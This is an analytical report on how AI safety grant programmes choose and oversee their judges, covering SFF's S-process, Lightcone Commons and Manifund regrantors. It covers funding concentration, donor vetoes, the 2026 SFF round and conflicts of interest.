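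The more noticeable difference is that when several donors or recommenders want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. *Lightcone Commons* gives the example of one donor who would fund a project up to $100,000 and a second who would go to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone. If their budgets are equal, they pay $50,000 and $100,000. If the second donor's budget is twice as large, they pay about $33,000 and $117,000.

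Sharing costs makes everyone's money go further than they might expect, so Habryka tells recommenders to list considerably more projects than their budgets would cover. Cost sharing also gives recommenders a reason to leave out a popular project they expect others to fund and spend the savings on personal favourites. The same trick works at SFF. Mowshowitz admits in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the process to some extent, but thinks everyone would notice. A donor who notices can give that person less money to direct next time. But donors would have to know the applicants well enough to spot a suspicious omission, which seems hard when there are hundreds of applications.

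A Lightcone Commons round ends only when every donor has approved their final grants. If one donor changes a budget or a list, all the others can respond. Habryka says that if donors keep making changes in response to each other without settling, he will broker a compromise or remove a donor, though he doesn't expect to need to.

### What a recommender thought of it

Zach Stein-Perlman served on SFF's Main Track, the largest of its three panels, in 2026. In July he published *SFF is very suboptimal*, a frank account of the job. He finds the basic idea attractive but thinks SFF carries it out badly. He guesses that SFF's grants still achieve more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same money. The chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that runs SFF, replied in the comments.

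Stein-Perlman found that the required tasks alone took much longer than the nominal 30 hours. For one task, he had an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and rate his interest in each, or about 20 seconds per application. Bugs at first made the task impossible to finish. SFC's chief executive replied that the bug he knew of affected three applications and that staff fixed it within a day of hearing about it. Recommenders had about 200 applications to skim, up from about 120 in 2025, but had to form opinions on only 50, and the required work was otherwise unchanged.

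That corrects some details but doesn't show that 30 hours is enough. Fifty evaluations in that time would leave 36 minutes for each, even if recommenders spent no time on meetings or skimming. Mowshowitz's account of the same round also supports Stein-Perlman. Mowshowitz has consistently spent more than the official 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and he still felt short of time in 2026 despite already knowing many of the applicants. He blames procedures that made recommenders return to every application several times for little benefit.

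SFF could change those procedures while keeping the same method. Lightcone Commons, for instance, lets recommenders ignore applications outside their expertise. But it tells new recommenders to expect at least 40 to 50 hours of work before they settle into a routine, so 30 hours was probably never realistic. The method also rewards extra work: donors decide near the end how much to trust each recommender, and Stein-Perlman noticed that people who put in more time tended to direct more money.

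Stein-Perlman also complained that the software regularly deleted his changes, that moving between applications was hard, and that AI had given the applications confusing names. SFC's chief executive said that staff had chosen the names by hand. He checked the edit log and found that one note had reverted to an earlier version and three had lost some text. He also denied that each recommender had to evaluate every application, since the software let them divide the work by claiming applications to investigate. These problems have little to do with the S-process itself, and better software would fix most of them.

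Stein-Perlman's more serious charge is that some recommenders' curves didn't reflect their beliefs. One experienced recommender's curves implied that no applicant should get more than $1.7 million, because any further dollar would be worth nothing. After Stein-Perlman objected, the recommender raised the limit for some applicants. A panel member commented that they might be the recommender described and that the figure made more sense in context, but endorsed everything else in the post. The chief executive replied to the post but didn't address the curves.

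A mistake like this can go unnoticed because the software produces a sensible-looking list of grants from almost any set of curves. The $1.7 million limit was easy to spot, but Stein-Perlman thought most errors were subtler. He suspected that several recommenders had left the settings for matching pledges at their defaults, since SFF explained the details only at the very end.

Recommenders also have to consider what other funders will do. If Good Ventures, the foundation that Moskovitz and Tuna set up, would pay for a project anyway, a dollar from SFF mostly frees up a dollar for Good Ventures. The project's curve should then be much lower than its merits suggest. Stein-Perlman thought recommenders gave this too little attention, partly because the software didn't prompt them to consider it and partly because nobody had trained them. The underlying difficulty comes from the method, though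 training and better prompts would help. Mowshowitz found himself combining many conflicting considerations into the value of a single dollar, and saw no way to avoid this without making the process even more complicated.

Applicants wait about five months for a decision. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, applications for the 2026 main round closed on 22 April and it expected to announce the results in September. SFC's chief executive said that Speculators had approved more than $8 million in faster Speculation Grants in April and May. These grants help applicants who need a modest sum quickly more than they help a group that needs a year's funding before it can hire anyone.

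The delay seems to come from SFF's timetable rather than the S-process. Lightcone Commons uses nearly the same method and plans a round every three months, with decisions two months after the deadline. Habryka set those targets before the first round ran, so they don't yet prove the method can be fast.

Stein-Perlman also thinks SFF retains too little knowledge from one year to the next. In an earlier essay, *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, he wrote that it had no institutional knowledge and started again with a new panel every year. A reply called both claims overstatements. Typically three to six of the six to twelve recommenders have served before, and SFC's paid staff and the 30 to 40 Speculators stay on.

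The published names are barely consistent with that reply. Three of the recommenders listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) returned in 2025: Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and Irene Solaiman. All three sat on the smaller Freedom and Fairness panels. Nobody named on the 2024 Main Track was named on it again in 2025, although some recommenders were anonymous and could have served in both years.

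Even when recommenders return, none is responsible for following a particular grantee from one round to the next, whereas a foundation's programme officer would be. A donor could fix this by keeping the same recommenders for years, and Lightcone Commons hopes its recommenders will stay on and update their lists each quarter. Habryka thinks the S-process could end up with better institutional memory than Coefficient Giving, though Stein-Perlman quotes him as calling this "pretty unproven".

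The hardest fault to fix may be that nobody can tell applicants what to expect. The total budget and each recommender's share aren't settled until the end, so even the recommenders have little idea how much a project will get. Stein-Perlman acknowledges that this is partly a consequence of leaving the donor in control. In 2025, SFF estimated that it would recommend between $10 million and $20 million, but it ended up recommending $34.33 million.

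## How much depends on which few people are judging?

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), one enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get a project funded, so the grants could change a lot with the people on the panel. SFF's published figures for 2025 give some idea of how much, because they show what each of its three tracks contributed to every grant. The Main Track had six recommenders, and the Freedom and Fairness tracks had three each. Applicants could flag a project for either or both of the smaller tracks. SFF separately lists the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages everybody's curves.

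### Grants that came from a single track

The simplest measure is the largest track's share of each grant. One track supplied at least 90% of the money for 46 of the 88 grants, and 30 of those received nothing from the other two tracks or the Synthetic Mean. Only nine grants drew on all three tracks.

| Track | Grants it recommended alone | Grants where it supplied at least 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom (3 people) | 17 | 28 |
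| Main (6 people) | 10 | 15 |
| Fairness (3 people) | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 30 | 46 |
| Money | $4.52M | $14.48M |
| Share of the round | 13% | 42% |

The 30 grants were mostly small, averaging about $150,000. The other 16 averaged more than $600,000. One of those 16 went to PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. The Freedom Track supplied $1,002,000 of the $1,014,000 grant, and the Main Track supplied the other $12,000. All but $20,000 of the total was a matching pledge, so PIBBSS had to raise $994,000 from other donors to collect the full amount. SecureBio, which works on preventing engineered pandemics, got all of its $754,000 from the Main Track.

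The three Freedom Track recommenders were Mowshowitz, Nell Watson and an anonymous recommender. Together they directed $13.99 million of the round's $34.33 million, or 41%, though SFF had expected their track to direct between $2 million and $4 million. They directed an average of about $4.7 million each, compared with $2.5 million on the Main Track and $600,000 on the Fairness Track. Applications flagged for freedom received $11.82 million from all the recommenders combined, so at least $2.17 million of the Freedom Track's money went to other applications.

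The track's share of SFF's recommendations rose from 17% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Manifund puts the Freedom Track's 2026 total at $31.22 million, again against an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. The estimates aren't binding, and Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026, can direct more money through the recommenders he trusts most. He seems to have ended both rounds with more confidence in this track than SFF expected at the start.

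### What the single-track count misses

A grant that came from one track may still have had supporters in the others. In Ana and Ben's round, Ana supplies all of the lab's $150,000, so a table like SFF's would credit the whole grant to her. Ben also thinks the lab is worth funding, but he has better uses for his own turns, and Ana has already paid by the time he might have contributed.

Something like this may have happened to SecureBio. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 results list $99,000 for it from the Freedom Track, on which Mowshowitz and Watson were already serving. A year later, they may have thought less of SecureBio, or they may have seen that the Main Track was giving it more than five times as much as before and spent their money elsewhere. The published figures fit either explanation.

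Recommenders also divided the work of investigating applications, so a zero can mean that nobody on a track looked closely. SFF's figures leave out other funders, and some of the 46 projects, especially the better-known ones, would presumably have found at least part of the money elsewhere.

All of that makes single-track grants look more precarious than they were. But SFF doesn't break a track's contribution down by person. A grant credited to the six people on the Main Track could have come from one of them, so the number of projects that relied on one person's enthusiasm could be higher or lower than 30.

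Twenty-eight of the 30 had already convinced somebody else at an earlier stage, when they received a Speculation Grant. SFF doesn't name the Speculator behind each grant, though, so the same person could occasionally have backed a project at both stages.

A better test would be to rerun the round without one recommender and see which projects received less money. SFF's software can already run this kind of simulation. Recommenders could also provide some evidence by publishing their own curves, which SFF allows as long as they don't identify anonymous colleagues and they protect applicants' privacy.

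### The same projects in front of different judges

The Main Track's named judges were all different in 2024 and 2025, so comparing the two years gives a rough idea of what happens when the judges change. In 2024, 36 of the 80 grants came entirely from one track, a larger proportion than in 2025.

Seven of the 15 projects that only the Freedom Track had backed in 2024 received another SFF grant in 2025. Five of the 14 that only the Main Track had backed also did, or six if the two Rethink Priorities teams funded in 2025 count as the same grantee. None of the seven Fairness Track projects did. It's hard to conclude much from these rates without knowing which projects reapplied.

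Of the 12 projects that returned, six had a different track as their largest contributor in 2025. The Main Track supplied all of Timaeus's $343,000 in 2024, but the Freedom Track supplied most of its $276,000 in 2025. The AI Policy Institute received $142,000 from the Freedom Track in 2024 and $1,635,000 in 2025, more than half of it from the Main Track. These projects clearly didn't depend on one panel's taste. But the amounts they received still changed a great deal, and the projects' own growth can explain only some of that.

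The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute also switched tracks, but this did not change what it was paid. The Freedom Track recommended $53,000 for it in 2024 and the Main Track recommended $85,000 in 2025. Speculators had already approved larger sums, $260,000 and $235,000, which did not depend on the tracks' recommendations.

The biggest gap of this kind involved the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University. Speculators approved $480,000 for it, 15 times the $32,000 that the 2024 recommenders settled on, although the same programme chose both groups. Part of the gap may be artificial, since the recommenders had little reason to work out an exact figure for a lab that would keep the larger sum anyway. In the 2025 round, Speculation Grants exceeded the final recommendation for seven of the 88 projects, by $590,000 in total.

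### Concentration among Manifund's regrantors

Single backers are more common on Manifund, as expected, since regrantors there decide alone. Manifund lists 146 grants to 88 projects in its 2025 cycle. Of those projects, 63 (72%) had only one regrantor. They received about $700,000 of the cycle's $1.98 million, an average of $11,000 each. The 25 projects with more than one regrantor averaged $51,000.

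The five largest projects received $865,000, just under 44% of the money:

| Project | From regrantors | Largest regrantor's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | Neel Nanda, $200,000 |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 | Joel Becker, $150,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $135,000 | Alexandra Bates and Lauren Mangla, $50,000 each |
| Apart Research | $115,000 | Richard Ngo, $100,000 |
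| A feature film about people gradually losing power to AI | $100,000 | Gavin Leech, $97,000 |

A list of several regrantors can therefore make a project's support look broader than it was. Apart Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, had four regrantors, but one of them gave only $50. Ngo, Leech and Becker gave $347,000 of the $365,000 that Apart, the film and Lyptus received from regrantors.

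Who matters most also depends on how much money a project needs. Ryan Kidd and Austin Chen made nearly half of the grants (68 of 146) with about 15% of the money, paying for things like conference travel and a searchable directory of people in AI safety. Nanda and Becker directed far more of the money but made only 33 grants between them. Kidd's judgment therefore probably matters more to someone who needs $2,000 to present a poster, while Nanda's or Becker's matters more to a new research group.

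These figures have the same weakness as SFF's. Manifund shows what a project has already raised, so a second regrantor who likes a fully funded project has no reason to add anything. Some projects also raised money from other users of the site. Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, raised $238,000 there in total.

### People who judge for more than one programme

An applicant rejected by one programme can apply to another, which helps most if different people are judging. At least eight of the 15 recommenders whom Lightcone Commons had confirmed by 1 November 2026 also had a public role in another programme.

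| Lightcone Commons recommender | SFF recommender | Other roles |
|---|---|---|
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 2021, 2024, 2025, 2026 | Publishes advice on where to donate |
| Oliver Habryka | 2021 | LTFF team in 2019; his organisation ran Lightspeed Grants in 2023 |
| Scott Alexander | 2024 | Runs ACX Grants |
| Nate Soares | 2025 | |
| Zach Stein-Perlman | 2026 | |
| Richard Ngo | | Manifund regrantor in the 2025 cycle |
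| Caleb Parikh | | Led the LTFF until it closed in August 2026; advises the Transformative AI Fund |
| Lowe Lundin | | Has headed the Transformative AI Fund since August 2026 |

Some of these people have been judging for a long time. Habryka was already answering questions in public about the 21 grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), which the fund's team chose through independent voting and discussion. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs his own grant programme, which covers many subjects besides AI. It received 654 applications and funded 42, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025). The programme rejected some good ideas because it lacked the money or expertise to handle them.

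Mowshowitz's opinion probably influences the most money. He has directed grants at SFF in each of the last three years and now advises donors on Lightcone Commons. He also shares his top picks with his readers, most recently in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If he misjudges a project, it may lose money from all three sources.

Still, the programmes have brought in a lot of people. SFF named 12 different recommenders across 2024 and 2025, Lightcone Commons has confirmed 15, and Chen and 13 other regrantors made grants in Manifund's 2025 cycle. Those 41 places belong to 37 people, as only Mowshowitz, Soares, Alexander and Ngo appear twice. SFF's anonymous recommenders could add to the overlap.

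Adding judges doesn't necessarily add independent judgments, because they may all work from the same information. In *The commons without the tragedy*, Lightcone Commons explains that it imports applications from Manifund, the LTFF and grantmaking.ai, another funding site. It also arranges debates between its recommenders, which should correct some mistakes but will probably make their opinions more alike. Lightcone Commons and SFF also share their main donors and several judges.

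The programmes have backed some of the same projects for years. In the round that included Lightspeed Grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had to adjust its totals because Lightspeed had recommended money for projects that already had Speculation Grants. When an applicant succeeds in both places, the two approvals may not be independent, because the second person may have known about the first approval.

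On balance, the new programmes seem to have given applicants more chances, though fewer than you would expect from the number of programmes. Lightcone Commons has seven recommenders with no public role in the other programmes covered here, and any of them can put a project on a list that donors follow. The closure of the LTFF has the opposite effect, since Parikh, who led it, is now one of 15 recommenders.

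### How applicants adapt to their judges

Mowshowitz first served as an SFF recommender in 2021, when the panel recommended $9.6 million. Afterwards he described what an organisation should do if it only wanted to get more money from the process, which included applying at all, asking for a lot, having an easily understood story about impact, and associating with insiders. He didn't think these habits were good for the world, but he thought it was fairer to explain them openly than to let only insiders know.

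Asking for a lot worked because of how recommenders drew their curves. By default, the value of each additional dollar fell in a straight line, reaching zero at the most the organisation could use. Suppose a charity needs $200,000, and the round's money runs out when another dollar is worth half as much as the charity's first dollar. If the recommender believes the charity can use only $200,000, the line reaches that halfway point at $100,000, so the charity gets $100,000. If the charity makes a plausible case that it could use $400,000, the halfway point moves to $200,000 and it gets the full amount it needs.

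In general, if the round stops when a dollar is worth a fraction *c* of the first one, and extra money stops being useful at *L*, the grant is *L*(1 − *c*). An applicant who can credibly claim to use twice as much therefore gets twice the grant, even though the project's first dollar is no more valuable. Recommenders could bend the line to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they clearly didn't do so enough. He worried that organisations would feel obliged to spend the money and grow, because a charity that stayed small would seem to need less next time.

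Recommenders had so little time that it helped a group to have an easily understood story. A group that planned to publish policy papers or gain influence fitted a familiar pattern, and recommenders tended to accept that this would do some good. A group that tried more ambitious projects, which would probably fail, had fewer results to show. After a few failures, people would start to wonder whether something was wrong with the organisation.

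Knowing insiders helped applicants learn that the fund existed and what it wanted. It also let recommenders rely on what they or their friends already thought of an applicant, which saved hours of checking. Recommenders were also more comfortable with people who seemed likely to behave as expected. The ideal applicant was therefore well known to the panel but not so close to a recommender that the recommender had to step aside.

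When recommenders did investigate an organisation, usually only one of them did so, and only for a few hours. Mowshowitz thought some six- and seven-figure grants were based on remarkably little investigation. He also saw opinions carry over from earlier rounds into later ones. One person's early impression can therefore lead a series of different panels to fund the same project.

These are one recommender's observations from a single round, and the funding situation was unusual. Each recommender would have returned a substantial part of the budget if given all of it, so an applicant mostly had to persuade one of them that the grant was better than no grant. SFF now receives more applications, so competition may have made this harder. But the donors still spend more than planned when recommenders find enough to fund. SFF's recommendations exceeded the top of its estimate by about $4 million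 in 2024, $14 million in 2025 and $35 million in 2026, so a credible case for a large budget is probably still worth making.

Applicants can flag an application for the Freedom Track, the Fairness Track or both, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 instructions. In 2025, applications flagged for both received $10.71 million, while those flagged only for freedom received $1.11 million. Some projects concern both subjects, but other applicants may have flagged both so that more recommenders would notice them.

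### Unusual grants and openly stated tastes

Most of SFF's grants concern AI, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* also lists funding for fertility, longevity, mathematics and memetics, the study of how ideas spread. This variety suggests that applicants haven't all learned the same lessons, or that recommenders don't all like the same things.

A single track supplied most or all of the money for several of the more unusual grants. The Freedom Track alone backed the Open Memetics Institute, with $100,000, and supplied $213,000 of the $220,000 for the Vitalism Charity Project, which works on extending human life. In 2024 it was the only track to support *Palladium*, a political magazine. The nine grants supported by all three tracks went to more conventional projects, including METR, FAR AI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

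The Fairness Track chose yet another sort of grantee. In 2024 it recommended $892,000 for academics at Brown, Berkeley, Rhode Island and Vanderbilt, none of whom received anything from the other tracks or the Synthetic Mean. Every track could evaluate every eligible application, so the others could have funded this work but preferred something else. A programme without that panel might well have funded none of the four.

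The single-track grants are also some of the best evidence that SFF's panels bring in different tastes. Requiring two tracks to agree would have protected Tallinn from one panel's mistakes, but it would also have ruled out many of the grants that made the round varied. Whether he should want that depends on how good the unusual projects turn out to be, which we can't tell from how the money was distributed.

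Applicants could plan better if judges stated their tastes openly, and a few now do. One is Max Harms, who manages the Corrigibility Research Fund for Lightcone Infrastructure. The fund pays for research on AI systems that let people correct them or switch them off. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* describes sorting applications into obvious rejections, obviously promising ones, mediocre ones, and ones that might be either very promising or a trick. It argues that only the last group deserves much time, and that the mediocre ones should usually get nothing because most of the benefit comes from a few exceptional successes. The first round drew more than 100 applications. About three-quarters looked unpromising on a first reading, and eight received a total of $132,000.

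An anonymous grantmaker on Lightcone Commons has listed whole areas to avoid. This person worries above all about superintelligent AI that doesn't share human goals, and mostly doesn't want to fund tests of AI systems' abilities and behaviour. They think testing can give a warning but can't solve the problem, and that it already gets too much money. They think most work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, is harmful to fund because it is likely to help people build more powerful systems before it helps make them safe.

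Several Manifund regrantors have funded this kind of work. Nanda, Kidd and Hobbhahn together gave $50,000 to Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for AI models. Nanda also gave about $20,000 towards two interpretability software tools, TransformerLens and SAELens. A team working on either subject would have a good chance with one of these regrantors and almost none with the anonymous grantmaker, however good its application.

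Publishing a strategy keeps such a team from wasting time, but it also shows other applicants what to write. The anonymous grantmaker plans to search Lightcone Commons for "superintelligence risk" and "superintelligence alignment" and expects to read every application that contains either phrase.

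## Who chooses the judges, and who can overrule them?

An applicant who studies the judges' tastes can still be surprised, because other people choose the judges, set their budgets, and can refuse to fund their picks.

| | Manifund | SFF | Lightcone Commons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the judges | Manifund's staff | SFF's organisers; Tallinn or an adviser picks the Speculators | Mostly Oliver Habryka |
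| Who sets their budgets | Donors and Manifund's staff, in advance | The donors, at the end of the round | Each donor separately |
| Who can refuse a grant | Manifund | The donors, and the company that runs SFF | Each donor, for their own money; Habryka can decline to process it |
| Whether refusals are public | Probably, since project pages are public | SFF announced one withdrawal, but its list of grants leaves out refusals | Lightcone had published no results by 1 November 2026 |

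Manifund's regrantors have the most freedom, though their budgets are fairly small. SFF's recommenders direct far larger sums, but they learn the amounts only when the round is nearly over.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says that either Jaan Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses the Speculators, so Tallinn also influences which applications the recommenders see. SFF's advisers include Andrew Critch, who co-founded the fund and helped develop the S-process, and Eric Rogstad. The two also make up the board of SFC, the company that runs SFF.

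SFF's organisers select recommenders with relevant expertise for themed rounds on subjects such as climate change, and presumably choose the main panel too. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Zach Stein-Perlman wrote that several of his fellow recommenders in 2026 were predictably bad choices. He acknowledged that donors can in theory disregard a bad recommender, but still expected the selection to matter. That seems right, because donors who ignore a weak recommender still miss what a better one would have found.

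Tallinn can also fund projects without the recommenders. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*, he discusses possible grants with Critch, Rogstad and a few anonymous people, two to five at a time, who vote to approve or disapprove each one. The committee approaches groups instead of taking applications. Stein-Perlman thinks SFF keeps its giving responsive to the donors' views. He considers this a strength but also blames it for some of SFF's other problems.

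### What happened in SFF's 2026 round

When SFF opened its 2026 round, Tallinn was the only donor. SFF pointed applicants to his priorities, which include liability laws, speed limits and off-switches for AI. Individuals needed a charity to receive the money for them, and companies generally had to be in the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia. Applications closed on 22 April. Dustin Moskovitz later joined Tallinn as a donor.

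By July, SFF had tried to add more eligibility rules. Stein-Perlman found them confusing and wrote that some were meant to avoid funding a large fraction of "advocacy" projects. He thought the rules had wasted recommenders' time and left various groups unsure of their status. Another recommender from the same round commented that SFF had suggested waiting until September, when it would have a final policy, before writing about their main concern. The recommender agreed to wait.

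According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC also invited advice from organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding. Nine accepted, and four of them let SFF publish their names: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. SFC asked the panel to review 30 to 35 proposed grants and either give a positive or negative opinion on each or abstain. It used the answers to decide which grants to "facilitate", or help carry out, and which to object to.

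These opinions weren't binding, and the panel had no formal role in the S-process. But SFC originally told Speculators and recommenders that the panel would vote on grants and could veto them. SFC attributes the mistake to internal confusion, for which its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, takes responsibility. The mistake may have affected the recommendations, since anyone who expected a veto had less reason to spend hours investigating a controversial project.

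Ashkie published a broader update on 9 September. Manifund quotes him as acknowledging that the process had caused confusion, delays and "backlash from some Evaluators" (SFC's term for the recommenders in this process). He also acknowledged that SFC had not facilitated some of the applications the Evaluators recommended. SFC now says it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI.

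SFF announced the results on 30 September. After some later corrections, it had recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants.

| Track | Recommenders | SFF's estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6 | $10M–$20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom | 3 | $2M–$4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness | 3 | $2M–$4M | $8.02M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | | | $10.40M |
| Total | 12 | $14M–$28M | $63.13M |

Moskovitz's arrival explains only part of the increase. Tallinn's share alone, $34.10 million, was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had expected the whole round to distribute. SFF has also exceeded its estimate in at least nine of 13 rounds since 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the results for 2025 and 2026.

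It was harder to predict who would direct the money. The three people on the Freedom Track directed an average of $10.4 million each, compared with about $2.2 million for each of the six on the Main Track. Readers of the announcement would have expected the Main Track group to matter most. An applicant who had studied the 2025 results might have predicted the difference, but SFF had left its estimate for the Freedom Track unchanged.

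On 3 October, three days after the announcement, SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation of a grant to John Wentworth, who researches AI alignment theory. In the notice, which Manifund quotes, SFF said it had learned of public statements by Wentworth that were "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF". Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, but Tallinn and Moskovitz would not pay the rest of the grant. He no longer appears in SFF's list of grants for 2026.

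### The argument over refusals

Tallinn and Moskovitz are giving away their own money, and the recommenders are their advisers, so a recommendation doesn't entitle anyone to a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund noted in its 2024 results that some recommended grants might not happen if Tallinn found them too difficult or time-consuming to finalise.

In the S-process, a single enthusiastic judge can get a project funded, which gives donors a particular reason to want a final check. Without one, the least cautious of twelve judges could decide how much risk the donors take. If a grantee provoked public hostility towards people who worry about AI, other groups the donors support could suffer. SFC says that it takes responsibility for the effects of grants it facilitates, and that it is most likely to refuse a grant when it thinks the risks outweigh the benefits.

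It's less obvious that SFC should have a veto as well as the donors. SFC considers the veto part of its basic freedom to act or not act, which is reasonable enough for any company that doesn't want to help with something it considers harmful. A donor who disagreed could presumably pay the recipient another way, as Tallinn did in 2023 when he gave directly to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. But the donor would have to make an extra effort for a project that their own organisers had just advised against.

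Recommenders may worry that their work no longer decides what reaches the donors, because SFC removed some of their choices after they had put a lot of work into the round. If they expect SFC to do this again, they may stop proposing projects it might dislike, and the donors will never learn that someone they trusted wanted to fund those projects. SFF made this worse by asking a recommender to hold off on public criticism. It may have just wanted to avoid an argument about an unfinished policy, but the delay kept one informed critic quiet while SFC was still deciding what to do.

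Applicants had the least chance to protect themselves, because SFC set out its position on violence and inflammatory work more than four months after the deadline, when it was too late for them to change their plans or decide not to apply. The limit on inflammatory work is also vague. Many campaigns annoy somebody, and applicants can't easily predict which ones SFC will decide have coarsened the debate.

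SFC did not reject all public campaigning. PauseAI, which organises protests and wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, received $1,497,000 in the 2026 round, and its German branch received another $38,000. SFC must have objected to something narrower than advocacy, but future applicants can't tell from these grants where the limit is.

SFC usually tells Speculators and recommenders how many members of its advisory panel were for and against a grant. It shows each organisation's response only to SFC staff and the donors. This lets panel members speak freely about other groups in their field, which is probably necessary if SFC wants honest answers. But an applicant may not learn what the panel said, and so may have no chance to correct a mistake or answer an objection.

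SFC could fix much of this without giving up its veto. It could publish its limits before the next deadline and apply them when a Speculator first considers an application, before anyone spends months on it. These changes will matter more if AI makes the world more chaotic, because SFC expects that it would then refuse more grants and consult the panel more often.

Clearer rules might not have prevented the dispute over Wentworth, because SFF says it learned of the statements only after announcing his grant. In its notice, as Manifund quotes it, SFF cites its general values rather than either of the limits from September. It doesn't identify the statements, so readers can't judge them from the notice. SFF at least disclosed what it had done. If it had quietly removed him from the list, he would have been spared a public condemnation, but outsiders could not have questioned the decision. When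 SFC turns applicants down in private, it likewise protects their reputations but its decisions get less scrutiny.

### Fewer vetoes at Lightcone Commons

On Lightcone Commons, one donor's refusal can't block another donor's grant. This was also partly true of SFF in 2026, since Tallinn could pay for projects that Moskovitz passed over. Lightcone Commons makes it easier for other donors to step in, because newcomers need only have a realistic chance of giving at least $50,000 in the coming round.

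Habryka, the platform's organiser, still has a good deal of control. He selects most of the recommenders, serves as one himself and can decline to process a grant. Donors can fund projects directly instead of relying on his recommenders, but few will have time to read hundreds of applications, so most will probably choose from the recommenders he offers. His right to decline a grant resembles the one that caused trouble at SFF. No results from the first round have been published, so outsiders can't yet tell how he uses that right.

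Some of the people involved already worry about having too few checks. Nathan Young, one of the platform's recommenders, asked on 23 November in *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (2026) how Lightcone Commons could avoid repeating the errors of 2022. He felt that freewheeling regranting might be back. He wanted the field to have a way, or perhaps several, to report bad behaviour, but he didn't know how to create one without discouraging people from speaking or acting freely. Austin Chen of Manifund suggested an "AI safety court" to settle allegations on behalf of events, community spaces and admissions processes.

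Funders could use such a court's decisions too, although Chen didn't propose this in his comment. An accused applicant would then have somewhere to answer the charge, which would be better than a notice from a donor. But an unfavourable decision could count against that person at every programme at once, whereas someone SFF rejects today can still ask Lightcone Commons or a Manifund regrantor for funding.

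### Two donors behind several programmes

Applying to another funder helps less when the same donors support both. Tallinn supplied 54% of the money for SFF's 2026 main round, and Moskovitz supplied the other 46%. They were also the two largest donors on Lightcone Commons' tentative list in July, together accounting for about $15 million of at least $24 million, though Tallinn's $10 million depended on other donors matching it. Lightcone Commons now expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round and no longer publishes each donor's share. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna also fund most of Coefficient Giving's grants, and Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact in 2025, before BlueDot began making small grants at scale.

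The two donors don't always fund the same projects. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list, they shared the cost of 70 grants, and Tallinn paid for the other 45 alone. One of them covered more than 90% of the cost in 16 of the shared grants. Moskovitz provided $1 million of the $1,019,000 for Dovetail, a theoretical research group, while Tallinn provided all $2.2 million for METR.

This pattern could exaggerate their disagreements. Moskovitz may have left some projects to Tallinn because Coefficient was already supporting them, and when both donors liked a project, the software still had to split the cost between them. Even so, the round probably funded a wider range of work than either man would have chosen alone.

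More recommenders can bring these donors a wider variety of projects, but only another source of money can support a project that both donors have decided against. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, decided not to fund research into whether AI systems might matter morally, although staff at Open Philanthropy had been interested in it. The subject still attracted money because other funders cared about it. Manifund lists AI welfare among Macroscopic's main interests, and Longview has had a private fund for work on digital minds.

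Newcomers can't easily approach many of the funders that don't depend on Tallinn or Moskovitz. Macroscopic doesn't respond to most proposals, Astralis doesn't accept unsolicited ones, and the OpenAI Foundation has no way to apply for AI safety grants. Manifund and the GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German technology investor started in September 2026, both accept applications from individuals and new organisations. Together they expect to give about $18 million in 2026, roughly 1% of the money in Manifund's table.

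## Where do conflicts of interest arise, and how are they handled?

Programmes choose regrantors and recommenders because they know the field, and AI safety is small enough that they often know the applicants too. A judge may have trained an applicant, worked with them, competed with them for donors or, like Becker and Long, shared a house with them. A programme would lose much of the knowledge it wanted if it excluded everyone with such a connection, but if it lets them judge, it will probably fund some projects that a stranger would have turned down.

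### What the connection is worth, and what it costs

The best measurement of this trade-off comes from medical research. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Danielle Li, 2013) studied 93,558 applications for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1992 and 2005. Committees of working scientists scored the applications, and the NIH funded them almost entirely in order of score. Li counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

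Comparing related and unrelated applicants directly would mislead, because scientists cite good researchers more often. The committees have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. To get around the problem, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members.

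She also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for these grants have usually done much of the research already, so she looked for papers they published on the same subject within a year of the review and counted those papers' citations. This worked whether or not the NIH had funded the application.

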